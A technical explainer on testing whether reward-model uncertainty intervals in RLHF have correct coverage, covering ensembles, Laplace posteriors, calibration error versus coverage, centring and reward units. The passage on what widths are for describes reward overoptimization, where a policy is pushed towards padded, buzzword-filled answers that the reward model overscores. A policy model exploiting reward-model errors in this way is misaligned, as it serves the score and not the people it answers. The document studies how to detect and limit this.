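# Testing whether reward-model uncertainty estimates have correct coverage

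## Reward models, uncertainty widths and coverage

A reward model is a neural network, trained on human comparisons, that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards answers people prefer. Many recent reward models also return a number that measures how uncertain each score is. One can combine the two numbers into an interval meant to contain the true reward. Coverage is the proportion of such intervals that do contain it, so 95% intervals have correct coverage if 95% of them contain the true reward. Testing this is difficult, mainly because nobody observes the true reward directly.

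### How comparisons become scores

RLHF usually starts from a language model already trained to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or politeness there is rarely a single right one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So annotators read a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The reward model learns to score responses from these choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model (the "policy") so that its responses score higher.

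The link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. For n comparisons in which annotators chose y⁺ over y⁻,

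loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the summed loss if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores two points below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged, which affects the choice of what to test.

In practice, developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a "head" that outputs one number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a vector z, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The simplest head is linear, r = θᵀz, with one weight in θ for each entry of z. If z stays fixed, training reduces to logistic regression on the differences z⁺ − z⁻ between the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses, which makes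 the linear head convenient for exact statistics.

### Two ways to obtain a width

The most common method is to train several reward models and see how far they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on identical data with identical settings. The members differed only in random seed, which set the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, added a form of bootstrapping, in which each member ignores a random half of the comparisons and counts the other half double. For K members with rewards r₁, …, r_K, the score and the width are

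r = (1/K) Σ r_k and u = √[ Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) ].

The width u is the ensemble spread, the standard deviation over members, and it is a rough estimate when there are few members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is about 71% for five. The relative error of the spread is about half that.

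The other method keeps one reward model and computes a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the weights θ given the data. The exact posterior has no simple form, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that is centred on the most probable θ and matches the curvature there. The curvature matrix is

H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + cI,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, I is the identity matrix and c expresses how strongly the prior holds the weights near zero. The factor w equals p(1 − p) for the predicted preference probability p. It is 0.25 for an even comparison and under 0.05 when the model is 95% sure of the outcome, because a result that was nearly certain beforehand teaches little. The posterior width of a response with summary z is

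u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

For example, a reward model with a single feature might be trained on 100 evenly matched comparisons whose two responses differ by 1 on that feature. With c = 1, H = 26 and a response with z = 1 has width 0.20. With 400 such comparisons, H = 101 and the width falls to 0.10. In either case, a response with z = 3 has three times the width. With many features, the same holds along each direction in feature space, and the width is largest for responses whose features hardly varied in the training comparisons.

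*RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, leaves out the factors w, as an earlier method did, because they change whenever θ changes and updating them each time takes a lot of computation. In the example above, this raises H from 26 to 101, so the width computed from 100 comparisons is as narrow as 400 would justify.

Either width gives an interval in the same way:

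from r − β·u to r + β·u.

The multiplier β sets how wide the interval is, and researchers often simply pick it. *RewardUQ* uses β = 2 for an ensemble of twenty small heads and β = 0.5 for the Laplace method. If the uncertainty were exactly normal and u exactly right, these would correspond to about 95% and 38% coverage, but *RewardUQ* gives no percentage for either. Such an interval has no nominal level (a stated rate at which it contains the truth) until someone assigns one.

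An interval of two standard deviations either side of an ensemble's mean reward does not necessarily have 95% coverage. If the true reward were another draw from the normal distribution that produced the ensemble members, the interval would contain it about 93% of the time with twenty members and about 86% with five, because both the mean and the standard deviation are estimated from a small sample. Actual coverage may be lower, because nothing in ensemble training ensures that the true reward resembles another member.

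### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much one learns, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be removed with more information. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric because no further study of the coin will improve on even odds for heads and tails. Someone who does not speak Swahili might also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would remove it.

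Preference data contain both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Coste and colleagues cite 60 to 75% agreement between human annotators, so even a perfect reward model could not predict every label. This disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, and the Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for it by predicting a probability instead of a winner. In the usual formulation, the reward function itself is fixed and has no randomness. *RewardUQ* explains that any uncertainty about a reward is therefore epistemic. It exists because the training set is finite, and it should shrink as more comparisons are added. Ensemble spread and posterior width are both meant to measure this uncertainty, and both are called "epistemic width" when they are used to build an interval for the true reward.

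Some methods instead assume that the reward of a given response is itself random. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to output quantiles of the reward's distribution for each response. An interval between two quantiles describes how much the reward varies, and some of that variation would remain with unlimited data. The interval can have good coverage for the next observed reward but give little information about how accurately the model estimates the average reward.

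Epistemic uncertainty also has two sources. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish uncertainty about which model in a chosen family is best from uncertainty about whether the family contains a good model. An ensemble easily captures only the first, because its members usually share an architecture, a pretrained network and a set of labels. If all the members reward long answers because that family of models learns length more readily than accuracy, the spread of their scores will be small.

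### Coverage and sharpness

For an interval I(X) around the reward R of a response X, Pan and colleagues write the requirement as

P[R ∈ I(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the tolerated rate of misses. With α = 0.05 the nominal level is 95%. Coverage is the probability on the left, the rate at which intervals built in this way contain the truth. An interval has correct coverage when the two agree, and it undercovers when coverage falls below the nominal level. Intervals that contain the truth more often than stated are conservative, which is a safer error but a wasteful one.

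A coverage rate is defined over repetitions of some procedure. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* gives an example that draws 30 observations from a normal distribution, computes the textbook 95% interval for the mean, and repeats this 30,000 times. The intervals contained the true mean in 95.0% of repetitions, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. For a reward model, one can repeat over responses, prompts or whole training sets, and the rates can differ, so a claim about coverage is incomplete unless it specifies what is repeated.

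In a hypothetical test, a reward model's 95% intervals for 100 responses contain the true reward 80 times. Estimated coverage is 80%, with 20 misses where about 5 were expected. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap. If the method really covered 95% and the results were independent, the count would typically vary by about two either side of 95, so a count of 92 or 93 would have been only weak evidence of wrong coverage. The shortfall also gives a rough idea of how wrong the widths are. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, and only 80% of them fall within 1.96 reported widths of zero, a typical error is about one and a half times the reported width.

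Coverage alone does not make an interval useful, since an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the outcome. Intervals should also be sharp, meaning narrow. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as a property of the forecasts only, so it can be computed without any outcomes, and recommends "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". The paper illustrates this with two weather forecasters. Each day has a state μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normal around μ with variance 1. One forecaster sees μ and predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The other ignores μ and predicts the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, every day. Both forecasters' 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time, but the first forecaster's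 extend 1.96 either side of the centre and shift with μ, while the second's extend 2.77 and stay fixed. Judging intervals by sharpness alone is worse than judging them by coverage alone, because the narrowest intervals in a comparison may be the most overconfident.

### What the widths are for

Developers mostly want widths in order to penalise uncertain rewards. A policy in training searches for responses that score well, and some score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that asks for a brief tip. The reward model gives a good, short answer 8.0 and a padded answer full of bold type and buzzwords 20.0. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the average of its group, here 9.0, so it pushes the policy away from the good answer and towards the padded one. A wide interval around the 20.0 would be a reason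 to discount it, and their method gives such responses less weight. Coste and colleagues subtract a penalty instead:

penalised reward = r − λu².

They treated λ as a setting to tune and found that 0.5 worked best when a system draws many responses and keeps the top-scoring one.

Widths also help to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. Liu and colleagues describe the usual rule: pick the pair whose reward difference has the largest posterior variance, since a label for that pair should be the most informative.

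Widths of the wrong size do more harm when they are used to penalise rewards than when they are used to choose what to label. Suppose response A has score 2.0 and width 1.0, response B has score 1.5 and width 0.2, and the penalty is λ times the squared width. With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 1.00 for A and 1.46 for B, so the policy learns to prefer B. If the widths are halved, the penalised rewards become 1.75 and 1.49, and the policy learns to prefer A. The labelling decision does not change, because A is the more uncertain response in both cases. Choosing what to label mainly requires ranking the responses correctly by uncertainty, but the size of the widths also matters if labelling stops once they fall below a threshold.

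Tuning λ can compensate for miscalibrated widths, but only if every width is wrong by the same factor. With widths half as large, λ = 4 restores the original penalties exactly, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that the free λ in such methods "may be absorbing miscalibration". However, a model may well be more overconfident about strange responses than about ordinary ones, and tuning also requires some measure of true quality. Assuming a normal distribution for the reward, Hahami and colleagues derive a value for λ that needs no tuning, 1/(2τ), where τ is the strength of the term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With λ fixed in this way, any error in the size of the widths changes the penalties used in training.

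### Three questions to keep apart

Papers on reward-model uncertainty use the word "calibrated" for several properties. At least three questions are involved, and they need separate tests:

1. Are the preference probabilities right? When the model gives 70%, do annotators choose that response about 70% of the time? This is preference calibration.
2. Do larger widths mark larger errors? This concerns only the ranking of the widths.
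3. Are the widths the right size? This is the question of coverage.

An ensemble's probabilities can be well calibrated even when disagreement among its members is a poor guide to its errors. Gleave and Irving tested ensembles on comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence, checked each group against human labels, and found the probabilities reasonably well calibrated. To measure error against a known truth, they then replaced the annotators with a reward model trained on the full dataset (later work calls this a gold reward model) and trained ensembles on labels drawn from it. For each comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's probability was from the gold model's, and tested whether this error was larger where the members disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and at best 0.36 with 42, which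 left most of the variation in error unexplained. They suspect that the members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model. In a separate experiment with human labels, choosing training comparisons by ensemble variance did no better than choosing them at random.

A method can also have good coverage but poor ranking, or the reverse. If it gives every response the same width, it may reach 95% coverage over a whole test set without identifying any doubtful scores. Multiplying every width by ten doesn't change the rank correlation between width and error, so even with a correlation near 1, a stated 95% interval could contain the true reward 95% of the time or 30%.

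## Calibrated preference probabilities and calibrated uncertainty widths

Preference calibration is the easiest of these three properties to test, because it needs only held-out comparisons with human labels. A reward model can pass the test whatever the size of its epistemic widths, and can fail it even when those widths are correct, yet researchers often report preference calibration as evidence that a reward model's uncertainty is reliable.

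### Expected calibration error

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define calibration for models that rank several items. For two items, the definition requires that

P(y preferred to y′ | predicted probability = q) = q, for every q.

A model rarely predicts exactly the same number twice, so in practice one sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes the expected calibration error:

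ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |f_m − p_m|.

Here n is the number of comparisons and n_m is the number in bin m. The observed frequency f_m is the proportion of comparisons in the bin for which annotators chose the response whose probability was predicted, and p_m is the average predicted probability. Suppose one bin has 600 comparisons, with an average prediction of 0.55 and an observed frequency of 0.56, and the only other bin has 400, with an average prediction of 0.80 and an observed frequency of 0.70. Then ECE = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.046.

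Preference datasets often store the chosen response in a fixed position, which can distort calibration measurements. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, the chosen response always comes second, so every label is 1. If one bins the predicted probability of the chosen response, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. A perfectly calibrated model that gives the response it prefers a 75% chance in every pair would then have an ECE of 0.375. *RewardUQ* avoids this by adding a flipped copy of each comparison with the opposite label, and Gleave and Irving bin by the probability of whichever response the model prefers.

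Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test set. With 1,000 comparisons spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone typically produces an ECE of about 0.03. Binning also biases the estimate downwards, because predictions that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note in *Beyond calibration*.

Papers now routinely cite ECE as evidence for a new method. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), ECE falls from 26.7% for the baseline to 5.2% for the best version on RewardBench, a common test set for reward models, while accuracy rises from 70% to 91%. Thies and colleagues found that ECE and accuracy usually improve together on a successor benchmark, though the link was weaker for mathematics and for following precise instructions. *RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 0.1 for all of its uncertainty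 methods. Those methods construct their widths in very different ways, so their similar ECE values are little help in choosing between the widths.

### Zero calibration error with zero coverage

Suppose a test set contains two equally sized groups of response pairs. Annotators prefer the first response with probability 0.9 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The reward model fails to distinguish the groups and predicts 0.6 for every pair, which corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The standard deviation of that difference across the ensemble members is 0.1.

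All the comparisons fall into one bin, with a predicted probability of 0.6. Annotators choose the first response in (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 60% of them, so ECE is zero apart from sampling noise. Swapping the two responses in every pair doesn't change this, since the prediction becomes 0.4 and the true probabilities become 0.1 and 0.7, which average 0.4.

The 95% interval for the reward difference is 0.405 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or 0.209 to 0.601. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true differences are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 and log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. The interval contains neither, so coverage is zero. The errors are about 18 and 12.5 times the reported width of 0.1.

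If the ensemble's standard deviation were 0.92 instead of 0.1, the interval would contain both true differences and coverage would be 100%. ECE would still be zero, because the prediction σ(r − r′) depends only on the scores, not the widths.

The problem can also occur when accuracy is high. If the true probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6 and the model predicted 0.75 throughout, it would favour the response more likely to be preferred in every pair. Its accuracy would be the best possible, and ECE would again be zero. The true reward differences would be 2.197 and 0.405, but the model would predict 1.099 for both. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a similar counterexample, a calibrated classifier with optimal accuracy whose probabilities are wrong for every individual case. They call the error that remains after calibration the grouping loss, which measures how much the true probabilities vary among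 cases that receive the same prediction.

One can estimate part of the grouping loss by splitting a bin. If the 0.9 pairs were all about code and the 0.3 pairs all about poetry, checking the two topics separately would reveal the problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that such a split gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, since it misses variation within each part. According to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025), variation within a bin matters most when the calibrated probability is close to the decision threshold. The threshold for choosing between two responses is 0.5, and in the first example the model gives a probability of 0.6 and favours the wrong response in half of the pairs.

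A second label for each pair would also help. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, consider X-rays for which a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The scans might all be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. One label per scan gives the same even split in both cases. Two doctors labeling each scan independently would often disagree in the first case but never in the second. Likewise, two annotators would agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16) if every pair had a true preference probability of 0.6, but 70% of the time in the 0.9/0.3 example.

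### Correct widths with miscalibrated probabilities

For the converse, take a set of pairs for which the posterior of the reward difference is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5, and suppose that the true differences of these pairs follow the same distribution. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to 4.94 and contains the true difference 95% of the time.

Most reward models compute the preference probability by putting the mean into the logistic function, which gives σ(2) = 0.88. This is the "plug-in" prediction. Annotators choose the favoured response only 81% of the time, so ECE on these pairs is 0.07 even though the widths are correct. The gap arises because the logistic function flattens as it approaches 1. A pair whose true difference is one standard deviation above the mean, at 3.5, has a probability of 0.97, which is 0.09 above the plug-in prediction. A pair one standard deviation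 below the mean, at 0.5, has a probability of 0.62, which is 0.26 below it. The average probability is therefore closer to 0.5 than the plug-in prediction.

The correct prediction averages the logistic function over the posterior. For a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, there is a well-known approximation, used for example in *Probabilistic Feature Selection and Classification Vector Machine* (2016):

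average probability ≈ σ(κm), with κ = 1 / √(1 + πs²/8).

With s = 1.5, κ is 0.73 and the prediction falls from 0.88 to 0.81. With s = 0.5, κ is 0.95 and the prediction falls only to 0.87, so the correction matters mainly when the model is very uncertain. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) studied the same correction in medical risk models. In its simulations with small to medium samples, averaging over the posterior improved decisions as much as a noticeably larger dataset would have.

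A good ECE for averaged probabilities doesn't show that the widths are right, even though the widths now affect the prediction. A difference of 2 with a width of 1.5 gives the same averaged probability, 0.81, as a difference of 1.45 with a width of zero, so both have the same ECE. On the pairs described above, the first has 95% coverage and the second has none.

Averaging the probabilities of an ensemble's members gives a prediction that is never more confident than the members are on average. This helps when the members are overconfident. But *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) found, in theory and on an image-classification task, that averaging well-calibrated members produces an underconfident ensemble, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports the same pattern. A poor ECE for an ensemble may therefore come from how its members are combined,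 so a report of ECE should state whether rewards or probabilities were averaged.

### Gleave and Irving's test against an oracle

Gleave and Irving found that reward models gave well-calibrated probabilities, but ensemble disagreement was only weakly linked to error. They trained their main reward model, which had 417 million parameters, on 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They also checked its probabilities on 2,284 unseen comparisons of news summaries. Calibration improved with larger models and more data.

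To test the ensembles' disagreement, they drew the labels from a gold reward model, which they call an "oracle labeler". The oracle gives the exact probability behind every label, so they knew the aleatoric uncertainty, and any remaining difference between the ensemble and the oracle was error.

They measured that error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions for each pair, which is zero when the predictions are equal and grows as they move apart. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' preference probabilities. The highest rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.36, and even then uncertainty explained only about 13% of the variance in error. Larger models did modestly better. Bootstrapping seemed to help slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error.

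This probably explains why choosing training comparisons by ensemble variance had not helped. They also tried choosing the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, which did no better than random choice either. They suspect that people often disagree about such pairs, so another label teaches the model little. Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty matters in practice because a well-calibrated 50% does not indicate whether more data would help.

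However, the correlation tests ranking, not coverage. Gleave and Irving had most of what a coverage test needs, since they could have used the oracle's reward difference as the truth for each pair, but they did not build intervals and count how many contained it.

A correlation of 0.36 could arise even if every width were correct, because an error is a single random draw and a response with a large width will often have a small error by luck. If the errors in reward differences were normal and every width exactly correct, the rank correlation would be about 0.37 when the widths typically varied by a factor of 1.5 either side of their median. It would be 0.45 if they varied by a factor of 1.65, and zero if the true widths were all the same. A low correlation could therefore mean either that the widths are wrong or that the true widths vary little. Only a coverage test, preferably repeated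 for narrow and wide intervals separately, would distinguish these explanations.

The choice of scale may also have pushed the correlation up. An ensemble spread of 0.3 in reward difference becomes a spread of 0.075 in probability for a pair at 50%, but only about 0.014 for a pair at 95%. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also shrinks as probabilities approach 0 or 1. Even an ensemble with the same reward spread for every pair could therefore show some positive correlation. The effect was probably modest here, because the 417-million-parameter model agreed with only about 62% of human labels on Reddit summaries, so most calibrated predictions must be fairly close to 50%.

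### Training with soft labels and the Brier score

Hahami and colleagues propose a way to obtain better widths. They point out that an uncertainty penalty is only useful if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty. They then argue that Bradley-Terry training harms calibration because it reduces a preference of 0.51 and a preference of 0.99 to the same hard label. Their remedy is to train on soft labels, which are probabilities instead of winners, with the Brier score:

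Brier score = (p − t)²,

where p is the predicted probability and t the label. An AI judge could supply soft labels if the developer asked it for a confidence score with each verdict. The proposal takes up one short paragraph and has no experiments behind it.

Soft labels do carry more information. In the 0.9/0.3 example with hard labels, a model that predicts 0.6 everywhere has an average Brier score of 0.24, and a model that predicts the true probabilities has 0.15. With accurate soft labels, the scores are 0.09 and 0. The gap is 0.09 in both cases, so the training objective favours the same answer, but soft labels remove the 0.15 that comes from label noise. A reward model should then need fewer comparisons to learn that the two groups differ.

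Most of this benefit comes from the soft labels, not the Brier score. Cross-entropy also accepts soft labels, and it is also lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. Hard labels do less damage than the argument suggests if they record real choices. If annotators are split 51 to 49, about half of the labels for similar pairs will go each way, and the model can learn this. Rounding a known probability of 0.51 up to a win loses that information.

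The proposal does not address the widths. The Brier score depends on p alone, and many combinations of reward difference and width give the same p, as the example with 2 and 1.45 showed. Training an ensemble this way gives every member a cleaner version of the same target, so the members will probably agree more closely. That is appropriate if the soft labels are accurate. But if an AI judge gives 0.9 to long answers that people choose only 70% of the time, every member can learn 0.9, and the ensemble will have a narrow interval around 2.197 when the true difference is 0.847.

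A posterior width depends on how much evidence each label represents. In the earlier one-feature example, 100 evenly matched comparisons gave a width of 0.20. Counting each soft label as one vote keeps the width at 0.20, but counting it as four votes reduces it to 0.10. Training with the Brier score does not determine which width is right.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) rules out the most obvious extension of the Brier proposal, which is to train the model to output a whole distribution over probabilities. It proves that, under broad conditions on the loss, no loss rewards such a model for reporting its epistemic uncertainty honestly, because the data contain only outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover ensembles or posteriors, whose widths come from the variation between members or from a prior and a likelihood.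 Accurate soft labels might be more useful in the test set, where their log-odds would supply true reward differences for a coverage test.

### What each check establishes

| Check | What it compares | What a good result establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Predicted preference probabilities and observed choices, averaged within bins | The probabilities are right on average for pairs that receive similar predictions | Individual probabilities, and widths of any size |
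| Rank correlation between width and error | The order of the widths and the order of the errors | Responses or pairs with larger widths tend to have larger errors | The size of every width, by any common factor |
| Coverage | Intervals at a stated nominal level and the true rewards or reward differences | The intervals contain the truth as often as stated, over the repetitions tested | Coverage within particular groups, the ranking of the widths, and sharpness |

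## Choosing the quantity and the kind of coverage to test

A coverage test compares intervals with true values, so the tester must first decide which true value each interval should contain. Human comparisons determine only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, in a unit that depends on how noisy the labels are, so they do not determine the score of a single response. The tester must also decide what to repeat, because the same intervals can have 95% coverage over one kind of repetition and 41% over another.

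### Rewards have no natural zero

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on reward differences, so a reward model's scores can shift by a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still give very different scores. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and for one pair of responses member A gives scores of 1 and 0 while member B gives 6 and 5. The sample standard deviation across the ensemble is about 3.5 for each response's score, but 0 for the reward difference, because both members score the first response one point higher.

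No number of extra comparisons would reduce the spread of 3.5, so it is not epistemic uncertainty. Policy training does not need the constant either. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) points out that a policy's probabilities for the responses to a prompt add up to one, so adding a constant to every reward raises the expected reward equally for all policies. A test of reward differences therefore does not leave out anything that training could use.

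Some methods do need a width for each response, and then the ensemble members must share a zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, wanted to combine members by taking their median or minimum score, which is meaningless if each member has its own constant. They added a penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles, applied to each member:

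centring penalty = (γ/n) Σ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

Member B's scores add up to 11, so with γ = 0.01 this pair contributes 1.21 to the sum, about four times its cross-entropy loss of 0.31. Lowering both scores by 5.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, removes the penalty and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Member A moves to the same scores, so the spread of each response falls to 0. *RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that researchers often overlook, since arbitrary constants can make the standard deviations far too large. Even so, its parameter search set γ to zero for three of the ten base models on which it trained ensembles of small heads.

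The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members' scores may still drift apart on new ones. A tester can instead centre the scores exactly by choosing a fixed set of responses to each prompt and subtracting each member's average score over that set. The tester must also centre the true rewards using the same set. Each interval is then for the difference between a response's reward and the average reward in the set.

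Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the constants matter in practice. They trained ten linear heads on one frozen language model with about 50,000 comparisons, then computed the variance across the heads for each prompt in four parts of RewardBench. Scores ranged from about 1 to 20.

| Part of RewardBench | Median variance of the preferred response's reward | Median variance of the reward difference |
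|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

If the errors in the two rewards were independent and similar in size, the difference would have about twice the variance of a single reward. Its variance was instead smaller in every part, by a factor of about three for chat and several hundred for reasoning. Chat has the smallest variance in raw scores (middle column) but the largest in differences (last column), so the raw scores would mislead anyone looking for the part with the most disagreement. The tiny variance for reasoning does not show that the heads are accurate there, because they all use the same frozen features and can easily share a mistake.

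### The unit depends on the label noise

The Bradley-Terry model assigns a 73% preference probability to a reward difference of 1 by a convention about noise. If annotators chose with probability σ(s·(r − r′)) for some scale s, we could infer only the product s·(r − r′) from their choices. A difference of 2 with s = 1 and a difference of 1 with s = 2 both give 88%.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let s vary with information about the annotator, such as age or education. An annotator with a large s reliably picks the better answer, and one with a negative s tends to pick the worse one. Their method learns s and the reward together, which requires assuming that one part of the formula for s is known and not zero everywhere. Otherwise one could double s and halve every reward without changing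 any probability.

For a coverage test, the true rewards must be in the same unit as the model's scores. If simulated annotators choose with probability σ(2(r − r′)), the target for an ordinary reward model's score difference is 2(r − r′). Comparing its intervals with r − r′ would make a perfect model look wrong by a factor of two. If the labels always favour the response with the higher true reward, the scale factor, which is 2 in the example above, becomes infinite, and no finite difference is the right target.

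A mixed group of annotators may have no common reward unit. Suppose half of them choose with s = 2 and half with s = 0.5, where s multiplies the true reward difference. For a true difference of 1, 75% of them prefer the better response, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 1.11. For a true difference of 3, 91% prefer it, which corresponds to 2.28. The true difference triples, but the Bradley-Terry difference only about doubles. Some undercoverage may therefore come from the Bradley-Terry assumption, even if the interval widths correctly describe the uncertainty from limited data.

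### The width of a difference

For an ensemble, one subtracts the two scores within each member and takes the standard deviation of the results. For a linear head with posterior covariance H⁻¹, the width is

u(y, y′) = √((z − z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ (z − z′)),

where z and z′ are the feature vectors of the two responses. Any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in z − z′. It does not cancel in the width of a single response, where it can dominate. The training comparisons never vary along such a feature, so H contains only the prior term c in that direction. With c = 0.01, one of the values in *RewardUQ*'s parameter search, a prompt feature equal to 1 adds a standard deviation of 10 to the score of every response.

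It is tempting to build the interval for a difference from the two separate intervals. *RewardUQ* does this to bound preference probabilities, by subtracting the upper limit of one reward from the lower limit of the other and vice versa. The interval becomes

(r − r′) ± β·(u + u′).

The standard deviation of a difference is never more than the sum of the two standard deviations, so this interval is never narrower than one built from the spread of the difference with the same β. With members A and B it is 1 ± 7.1β, even though the members agree completely on the difference. The two intervals are equal if the two scores sum to zero in every member, because each score is then plus or minus half the difference, and the two half-spreads add up to the full spread. Centring therefore helps *RewardUQ*'s bounds too, but only to the extent that it brings the sum of the two scores in each test pair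 close to zero.

Liu, Lu and Sun use a different shortcut. They want to test whether one answer is really better than another, and they add the two variances:

variance of the difference = u² + u′².

The two reward estimates can't be treated as independent just because the answers come from different language models. The uncertainty is in the fitted weights θ, which both rewards use. Suppose the answers have features (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and the covariance of the weights is the identity matrix. Each reward has variance 1.81, so adding the variances gives a standard deviation of √3.62 = 1.90 for the difference. The features of the difference are (0.1, −0.1), so the correct standard deviation is √0.02 = 0.14. At the 95% level, adding the variances means the estimated difference would have to exceed 3.73 before the test called one answer better, when 0.28 should be enough.

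The intervals can also be too narrow. If the second answer had features (−1, −0.9), the correct standard deviation would be 2.69, and intervals based on 1.90 would have about 83% coverage. For answers that are not independent, Liu, Lu and Sun offer an upper bound on the variance, (u + u′)², which is equivalent to subtracting separate endpoints. This bound is conservative, but in the first example it gives a standard deviation of 2.69 when the correct value is 0.14. Using z − z′ directly takes no more computation and makes both approximations unnecessary.

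### Repeating the training or changing the test pairs

A 95% confidence interval has correct frequentist coverage if, over many independently drawn datasets, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. To test this for a reward model, one fixes the true reward function and a pair of responses, then repeatedly draws a new set of comparisons, trains a new model and checks whether its interval contains the true difference in reward. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that intervals for single rewards reach this coverage as the number of comparisons grows, and coverage in their simulations was close to the target. Testing a large reward model this way takes a lot of compute, because every repetition needs a training run.

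A test that takes less compute trains one reward model and checks its intervals on thousands of test pairs. It measures coverage for the model that a developer will use, but the result can be far from 95% even when every width is correct. In a linear reward model with a single feature, the error in the reward difference between two responses is (θ̂ − θ)(z − z′), where θ̂ is the estimated weight, θ is the true weight, and z and z′ are the responses' feature values. The width is u·|z − z′|, where u is the standard deviation of the weight. The size of the error divided by the width is therefore |θ̂ − θ|/u for every pair. If this ratio is below 1.96, all of the model's intervals contain the true difference, and otherwise none of them do. Coverage over pairs is 100% for 95% of training sets and zero for the other 5%, and testing more pairs adds no information.

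Coverage varies less from one training set to another as the number of features grows. With 100 equally important features, and test pairs that differ in every direction, coverage for a typical training set would be between about 93% and 97%. But if the test pairs differ mainly in a few features, such as length and formatting, coverage will depend heavily on how well the model happened to learn them. It is worth training several reward models, each on fresh comparisons, and reporting the coverage of each.

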